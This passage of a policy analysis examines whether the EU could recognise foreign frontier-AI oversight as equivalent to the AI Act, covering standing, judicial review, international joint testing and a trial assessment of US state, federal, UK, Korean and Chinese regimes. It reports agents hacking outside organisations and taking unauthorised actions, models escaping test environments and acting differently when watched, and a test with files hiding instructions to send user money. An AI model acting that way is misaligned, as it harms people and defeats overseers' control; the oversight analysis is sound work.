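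If European companies stop sending records to a country without adequate protection, the records stay in Europe, but refusing to recognise a country's AI oversight would not keep the danger away. Criminals could use a model that nobody sells in Europe to attack a Polish power station, and a developer could lose control of a model that it uses only in its own offices. A finding about market access could reduce these risks only by persuading the foreign government to supervise its developers better. The prospect of market access is a weak incentive for a developer with no European customers.

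### Who could challenge a finding

Max Schrems could complain about Facebook because it was sending his own data to the United States. There may be no similar claimant for a catastrophic AI risk, because almost everyone faces the same danger before an accident. A lawsuit afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

EU law makes this problem worse. People who ask the General Court to annul EU legislation must show that it concerns them directly and individually. Under the Court of Justice's 1963 *Plaumann* judgment, they are individually concerned only if something sets them apart from everyone else. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* describes the effect in *Carvalho*, where more than thirty people and an association of Indigenous Sámi challenged the EU's 2018 climate laws. They argued that climate change harms each person differently. The Court of Justice replied that this did not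 distinguish them individually, and that alleging a breach of their fundamental rights was not enough to let them sue. Critics call the result the Plaumann paradox, because the more people a measure harms, the harder it is for any of them to sue, and a risk to the whole population would be the extreme case.

The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, its 2024 ruling on Swiss climate policy, it let an association of older women bring a case, although it turned away four women who had applied individually. It later refused to extend the new rule to associations complaining about toxic waste dumping in Italy, because it considered climate change a special case. A group worried about AI could not count on better treatment. The EU has also not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court of Justice does not have to follow the human rights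 court on standing.

Scholars disagree about whether the Court of Justice has started to relax its rule on standing. Its adviser proposed a more realistic test in *Nicoventures*, a case about a ban on flavoured heated tobacco. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* reports that the judges did not follow this advice, but Burelli (2026) cites the case as an example of more flexible standing.

A challenge to an AI finding might not have to meet the *Plaumann* test of individual concern. The treaty does not require individual concern when someone challenges a general act that is not legislation and needs no implementing measures. A Commission finding would probably qualify if it took effect without such measures. The claimant would still have to show direct concern, meaning that the finding changes their own legal position. A resident of Leipzig who only fears a dangerous model would probably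 be unable to show this.

Medicine authorisations are a close comparison, because the Commission grants them after a technical assessment of risk. Chambers' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* explains that the General Court has been restrictive about who may challenge such decisions, but that companies with a concrete economic stake usually can. By analogy, a French developer that had to follow the whole AI Act might be able to challenge a finding that exempted its American competitors. Its commercial interest could then serve public safety, but would stop doing so if the developer decided to seek the same exemption.

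Data protection offers another route to court, through the national authorities. Frontier AI lacks this route because the European Union's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules, though national authorities can ask it to act. If the Commission recognised a foreign regime, it would therefore also decide what to do about complaints that the regime was failing, and no independent authority could bring those complaints before the Court of Justice. A judge in an ordinary damages case could still refer the question, but only after the damage had happened. This could arise if, for example, a company sued a developer over a cyberattack and the developer relied on the Commission's recognition in its defence.

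The EU has already dealt with a similar gap in environmental law. Under rules based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice, environmental groups can ask an EU institution to reconsider its own decision and go to court if it refuses. Agence Europe's *EU General Court criticises Commission for approving France’s 2023-2027 strategic plan* reports that in October 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to re-examine its approval of French farming plans, after a challenge by ClientEarth and Collectif Nourrir. Campaigners can also use this route for very diffuse harm. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) in Case T-120/24 concerned a request to review every member state's greenhouse gas limits. A law on AI recognition could give qualified research or consumer groups the same right, which would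 probably do more for accountability than waiting for the courts to change *Plaumann*.

### How strictly judges would review it

The Court of Justice reviewed Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield strictly because privacy is a fundamental right. The Court normally gives institutions more freedom to assess complicated facts. Lynskey and colleagues give competition decisions as an example. In such cases, judges mainly check whether the institution followed the procedure, gave reasons, stated the facts accurately and avoided a manifest error or a misuse of power. An equivalence finding about AI would depend on technical predictions, so it would probably receive this lighter review.

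A challenge can succeed even under light review. In a case summarised by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a professor, Martijn Nouwen, asked the Council for correspondence about a code of conduct on business taxation. The Council identified 75 emails, withheld 19 and released one only in part, citing international relations and economic policy. In September 2025 the General Court accepted that the Council had wide discretion, but it examined the emails and found that three should have been released in full. It also found that refusing to release harmless passages from the others was a manifest error. Judges would find it much harder to decide whether a foreign regulator's tests would detect a model that could help someone make a pathogen than to see that an email is harmless.

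Courts can handle technical questions better by checking how an institution reached its answer. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), EU judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. They held that an institution may depart from expert advice if it gives reasons of comparable scientific quality. The AI Act already provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If the Commission had to obtain the panel's opinion before recognising a foreign regime, judges could compare the Commission's reasoning with that opinion.

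A claimant could also rely on the Charter. Article 2 protects life, Article 3 protects physical integrity, and Article 35 requires all EU policies to ensure a high level of health protection. Articles 7 and 8 would matter if a recognised regime gave a foreign government access to what Europeans type into a model. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice chose strict review partly because the interference with privacy was extensive and serious. Mass deaths caused by an AI system would be worse than surveillance, so there is a good argument for reviewing an AI equivalence finding at least as strictly.

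The argument has a weakness, though, because a law that orders companies to store everyone's phone records interferes with privacy immediately, whereas an AI finding would only expose people to a danger that somebody else creates and that may never materialise. The Strasbourg court held in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that a government can violate rights by doing too little about a danger, but judges in Luxembourg would have to take a similar step for AI. Until they did, the Commission could expect more freedom than it has with data, and a lax finding would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

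### What the joint tests measured

A legal test of equivalence is useful only if someone can apply it. Government AI institutes have been trying to develop common measurements since November 2024, when they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

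The members had run three joint tests by July 2025. The second, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest covered AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The institutes wanted to learn about testing methods more than about the models, which they did not name.

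One part of the third test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. According to *International joint testing exercise*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, this part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, an agent might have to read a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

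The agents did badly, with a highest pass rate in any language of about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. An earlier test based on conversations had pass rates of up to 99%, but it used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough. The institutes also used two other models to judge the results. These models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

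The pass rates also depended on what the institutes counted as safe. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed the file task if it obeyed the hidden instruction or if it refused the innocent task altogether. That standard is sensible for a company choosing an office assistant, but a regulator who cared only about preventing theft would count the refusal as a pass. Two governments could therefore publish different safety scores for the same behavior by the same model.

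The other part of the test measured hacking skills. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran it, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) records. They gave two models the same puzzles and varied the test conditions:

- Changing the wording of the instructions lowered one model's success rate on a set of puzzles from 67.5% to 62%. A different change lowered the other's from 56.5% to 50.8%.
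- Raising the setting that makes a model's answers more random reduced one model's average score by about 39%.
- Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference.
- One task told the models to open a file that did not exist under that name. This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

UK AISI did not consider the effect of the wording significant overall, but a few percentage points matter when a law sets a threshold. If a country banned models that solved more than 65% of these puzzles, the first model would be illegal with one set of instructions and legal with another. Faults in the testing software were a bigger problem. Seah and colleagues found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tests may therefore have underestimated both models, and in a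 test for dangerous skills, this kind of error makes a hazardous model look harmless.

### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the network published a summary of its discussions, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It contains eight points of agreement and five open questions, which overlap:

| Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|
| Decide in advance what a test is for, and whether it should show a model's best or usual performance | Whether to begin with a theory of how the skill being tested could cause harm |
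| Explain methods well enough for others to repeat the test | Which details to keep secret because they could help someone misuse a model |
| Describe each test separately, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists | How flexible a standard report should be |
| Check the quality of results, even with limited resources | What to prioritise when money, time and staff are short |
| Estimate uncertainty, imitate real use, and consider different languages and cultures | How to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it |

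The points on which the institutes agree concern good scientific practice. They don't cover how dangerous a model may be or which result should stop a release. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, called the consensus "preliminary" and said that its AI centre would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

The institutes completed their first joint guidance in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreed methods should make results easier to compare. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), shows why this is difficult. Evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but they may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that suits one model can fail to reveal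 what another can do. A foreign regulator that used the same prompts for every model might produce consistent scores and still miss a dangerous ability.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of a model's abilities. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. A regulator concerned with catastrophe would need most of these. The network plans to cover agents next, and its members have begun to publish on the open questions. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, for example, argues that tests should reflect the setting where people will use a system.

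Models also often recognise when they are being tested, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after release.

### Would a risk be easier to compare than a right?

There is a serious case that AI equivalence would be easier than adequacy. A regulator can test AI models directly, as it can aircraft, and so few developers build frontier models that it could test every model rather than a sample. Governments can also adjust thresholds as they learn, which they cannot do with the essence of a right.

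Governments' interests may also be closer on AI safety than on data protection. In both Schrems cases, the threat to people's rights came from the foreign government itself, whereas the US and the EU both want to prevent an engineered epidemic. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose that the EU's AI Office and the British institute recognise each other's test results and align their methods for setting risk thresholds. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that standard tests could support both voluntary and compulsory systems. Two governments could then use the same evidence under different laws.

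This case is convincing for individual test results, but an equivalence finding concerns supervision. A careful developer may produce a safe model in a country with a useless regulator. Testing that model gives little evidence of whether the regulator would stop the next developer from releasing a dangerous one. EASA could test-fly the 737 MAX, but it still had to ask how the FAA had approved it. Shared interests also have limits, because a government that fears falling behind its rivals may accept more risk than its neighbours would.

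The opposing argument starts from the lack of an agreed standard. The Article 29 Working Party could build on agreed privacy principles, but Martino Lena argues that for frontier AI, the AI Office still enforces rules whose key terms developers partly define for themselves. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That is the cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report less danger. Better science cannot settle such choices, because they depend on whether people would rather overestimate or underestimate the danger.

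Secrecy is an even harder problem. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend separate testing when evaluators need highly sensitive information or special access to a model. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI institute asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results, but accepts that they should withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons and methods for defeating safeguards. A foreign assessor can therefore inspect ordinary tests fairly easily, but may see only the conclusions of those that matter most for catastrophic risk. Courts and any outside group with a right to challenge the finding would have the same difficulty.

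The lack of a common measure of safety is probably the more manageable objection. Governments can compare regulators' powers to demand records, order tests, delay releases and punish false reports even if they don't agree on a safety score. They could require developers to disclose choices such as how they count refusals, as Martino Lena proposes, and then judge those choices themselves. The Working Party also assessed enforcement without a numerical measure of privacy.

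Joint testing partly solves the secrecy problem. The British and American institutes have tested an OpenAI model together before its release, so neither had to rely entirely on the other's report. But joint testing depends on trust between governments and on access that developers may refuse. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the British institute early access to its Mythos 5.1 model. For a country that is not a close ally, the Commission might have to judge the most sensitive tests from a summary written by the government it was assessing.

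## A trial assessment of today's AI regimes

No authority has assessed another jurisdiction's AI oversight regime the way the Commission assesses foreign privacy law, so the trial below is only an illustration. In this hypothetical, the EU has added a deemed-compliance clause for foreign regimes to the AI Act, and the Commission applies the essential equivalence test from data protection law.

### The European yardstick

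Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have four special duties under the AI Act. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules and commitments, notes that the Act states these duties broadly. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice.

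*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Signatories must check for four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must normally bring in outside evaluators for each new model, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. Signatories must also protect their models against outside criminals, disloyal staff and the model's own attempts to copy itself elsewhere.

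The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now use fines to enforce its demands for documents, tests and corrections. In extreme cases, it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to a Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

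There is little evidence so far of how these powers work in practice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its first major case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and lawyers disputed the Act's reach (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters reported that both companies were likely to face EU investigations (carried in Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic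 και OpenAI*, 2026).

If the Act does not cover those tests, the standard for judging foreign regimes has a serious gap. A foreign government could also point out that the EU is asking for proof of effective enforcement when it has been enforcing its own rules for only four months.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their text, so the differences from the EU are larger than the differences among them:

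| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate smaller models | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | The same weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight | As in California | As in California |
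| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; must meet the Code's criteria | Published; the developer chooses its methods | Published, in more detail | Published, from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published | Published |
| Outside check | Evaluators test new models, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
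| Regulator can test or withdraw a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies in Illinois too.

Because the computing thresholds differ, any model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations falls under the EU's strictest rules but outside the state laws. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen such models in May 2026 and only three above 10^26. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher, since developers often keep their figures secret.

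The dangers also overlap less than their names suggest. Under the state laws, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The text published by the New York State Senate therefore probably does not oblige a developer to plan for an attack in which a criminal gang picks the targets, supervises the work and uses the model to write the code that shuts down a hospital network, even if more than 50 patients could die. The Code's category of cyber offence has no exception for attacks that people direct.

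New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of the EU's, but it applies to fewer incidents. If hackers copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody gets hurt, the Code requires the developer to tell the AI Office within five days. In all three states, the developer does not have to report the theft, because stealing weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A regulator would want to hear about the theft before anyone used the stolen model, when there might still be time to limit the damage.

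The widest gap is in verification. State officials receive documents but have no power to test a model or stop its release. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions. Developers must follow their own published frameworks, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also finds it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

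Illinois's audits partly fill this gap. The auditor must have access to unredacted material, no financial interest in the developer and a fee that does not depend on the result. But the developer can redact trade secrets and security details before it sends the report to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, whereas an outside evaluator under the Code tests the model.

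Fines differ by orders of magnitude. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million, while California could seek $1 million for a single violation.

The best defence of the Californian law is that it has a different purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government gains ways to check their claims. The study calls the law a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy, but says California still needs stronger evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The prospect of better evidence is a good reason to pass such a law, but it gives another government little reason to stop supervising the same developers.

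The states do better than the EU on models that companies use internally. Large developers must send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. With such summaries, the EU might have learned of last summer's incidents sooner, whatever the courts decide about the AI Act's reach.

### What the Commission could recognise in each state

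None of the three states can receive a full finding, because none has a regulator that can examine a model. The Commission could still recognise a single duty in a single state.

Incident reporting in New York is the most promising case once the law takes effect in January 2027. Its 72-hour deadline is shorter than three of the EU's four deadlines, and longer only than the two-day limit for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. New York's new AI office may also pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could plausibly include the EU AI Office. California and Illinois name a narrower group of recipients. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists California's as the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and the text of the Illinois bill is similar.

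The Commission could therefore let a developer file one report in New York, provided that the developer used the EU's definitions of an incident, met the two-day limit and sent a copy to Brussels. This would spare the developer little more than filling out a second form. But it would be an easy way to test recognition, because the AI Office could quickly compare the reports it received with incidents it learned about elsewhere.

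From 2028 the Commission could also accept Illinois audits as evidence about a company's internal controls. It should require the unredacted report, which would give the AI Office more information from the audit than Illinois itself has.

For now, the sensible decision on California is to refuse recognition and publish what its regime would need to add: a broader definition of an incident, shorter deadlines and some power to check what developers say. California could then decide whether recognition was worth passing a new law.

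It would be much easier for California to recognise the EU regime than the reverse. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any state law. If California's law had a clause for recognising foreign rules, the state could accept most of the EU's and add only its own requirements for a 24-hour alert, summaries of internal risks and perhaps published frameworks. This would come close to full recognition, and California would give up little because its law grants it few supervisory powers.

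### Washington, London, Seoul and Beijing

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that few other regimes would do better. One of them, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

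*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Most had institutions in place but were weaker on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report warns against treating its results as a ranking. Both surveys found the main weakness in checking, where the American states are weak too.

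The **US federal government** tests more frontier models than the states do, but no binding law governs the testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give officials access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. The Commission has accepted an executive order before, Executive Order 14086 for data, but that order was public and bound the agencies it covered. The Commission could not responsibly recognise the June framework, because companies may leave it and outsiders cannot read it.

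The US government can also exert real power over a developer. On 12 June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But cutting off foreigners to protect US security doesn't necessarily mean supervising the models for foreigners' benefit. A federal statute could change the assessment. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the auditors that large developers hire.

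The **United Kingdom** has one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, the AI Security Institute, but no statute on frontier AI for the Commission to recognise. The institute depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to delay a release. It does publish awkward results, including, according to Schwab and colleagues, nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The Commission could accept the institute's test reports as evidence without making a finding about British law.

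**South Korea** has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A finding conditional on extra rules would suit Korea best. Korea could require outside evaluation and faster incident reports only for models sold in Europe, much as Japan adopted Supplementary Rules for EU data.

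**China** supervises its AI developers closely, but its 2023 rules on generative AI are mainly about content. They require companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. They exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do little to control a dangerous model still in the laboratory. The Commission would also struggle to verify how Chinese officials apply the rules, and would have to refuse to recognize them as equivalent.

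Refusing to recognize a country's AI regime need not shut its developers out of Europe, because the AI Act already lets each firm submit its own evidence. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines, which suggest comparing the developer's measures with the Code's point by point and say it may face more requests for information and model access. A Chinese or American developer could include its government's test reports in its evidence, and the AI Office could check them against its own tests.

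| Regime | Possible finding | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| California | Refused for now | Narrow definition of an incident; no power to check |
| New York | Limited to incident reporting | EU definitions, the two-day limit and copies to Brussels |
| Illinois | Limited to audits of internal controls, from 2028 | Unredacted audit reports |
| US federal framework | Refused; test results count as evidence | Voluntary and largely secret |
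| United Kingdom | None; test results count as evidence | No statute |
| South Korea | Conditional on extra rules | Lower threshold, outside evaluation and larger penalties |
| China | Refused; firm-by-firm evidence | Mainly about content; hard to verify |

Few of the developers that would seek recognition are based in countries whose regimes could earn it. According to published estimates, no developer based in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had trained a model above California's threshold by July 2026, so recognizing one of those countries' regimes would benefit few companies.

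### Clauses against known failures

Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield failed partly because the Commission had political reasons to approve them and could ignore its advisers. An AI clause could require the Act's scientific panel to publish an opinion before the two governments announce a deal, and bar the Commission from approving a regime the panel rejects. This would give unelected experts a veto over a decision with large diplomatic consequences, and some governments would refuse to show them classified tests. A softer version would let the member states override the panel by a large majority, provided they did so publicly and gave their reasons.

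To guard against **rules that exist only on paper**, the Commission could require a two-year enforcement record and follow several randomly chosen cases from the first report to the final decision. Galexia exposed Safe Harbor's weaknesses in four weeks with public documents, so sampling need not be expensive. The main drawback would be delay. New York and Illinois could not qualify before 2029, and the EU's own regime would fail the same test until August 2028. Short trial findings for a single duty, like the one suggested for New York, would let the Commission gather evidence in the meantime.

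The Data Privacy Framework has no clause that ends a finding automatically when its legal basis disappears. Such a clause matters most when a government can easily revoke that basis, as with the federal framework. State laws are a safer basis because, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, the president generally cannot displace them without an act of Congress. But a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a finding ended suddenly, the AI Office would have to supervise developers whose files it had not read for years. It could require developers to keep a current EU file in reserve, but they would then lose much of the saving that recognition was meant to bring.

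The EU may have **too few people to assess foreign AI regimes**. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Those people would supervise developers, so the EU would need more staff to assess foreign governments. The pool of experts is also small. Since working on the Carnegie study, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

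The EU could charge developers for assessments, much as New York will make large developers share the cost of its AI office, but the assessors would then depend financially on a few companies. The EU could also make assessors wait before joining a company they have judged, though a long waiting period would deter some of the best candidates. If the Commission limited the number of assessments it runs at once, small countries would probably wait longest.

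The last problem is that **a model's weights can move to a third country** after the Commission has recognised the developer's home regime, which resembles onward transfer in data protection. Suppose a Californian company copies its model to a rented data centre in a country with weak security and no AI law. Local officials or thieves may then be able to reach the weights. Recognition should therefore cover a model only while the weights stay with the developer, or with a host that accepts the same security duties and inspections. The developer would have to notify the AI Office before moving them. These conditions would make it more expensive to serve distant customers from data centres near them, and the AI Office would need to track copies in many places.

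No such clause can control weights that a developer has published. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and offer the result from another country. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deals with part of this problem. It does not hold the original developer responsible for a stranger's modified version, and it treats the stranger as a developer if the new version meets the law's definition. That is fair to the original developer, but it does not help if the stranger is outside Illinois's jurisdiction. The EU could refuse to extend recognition to published models and require its own tests before release. Developers of open models would then face a heavier burden than developers of closed ones, even though outside researchers can examine open models much more easily.
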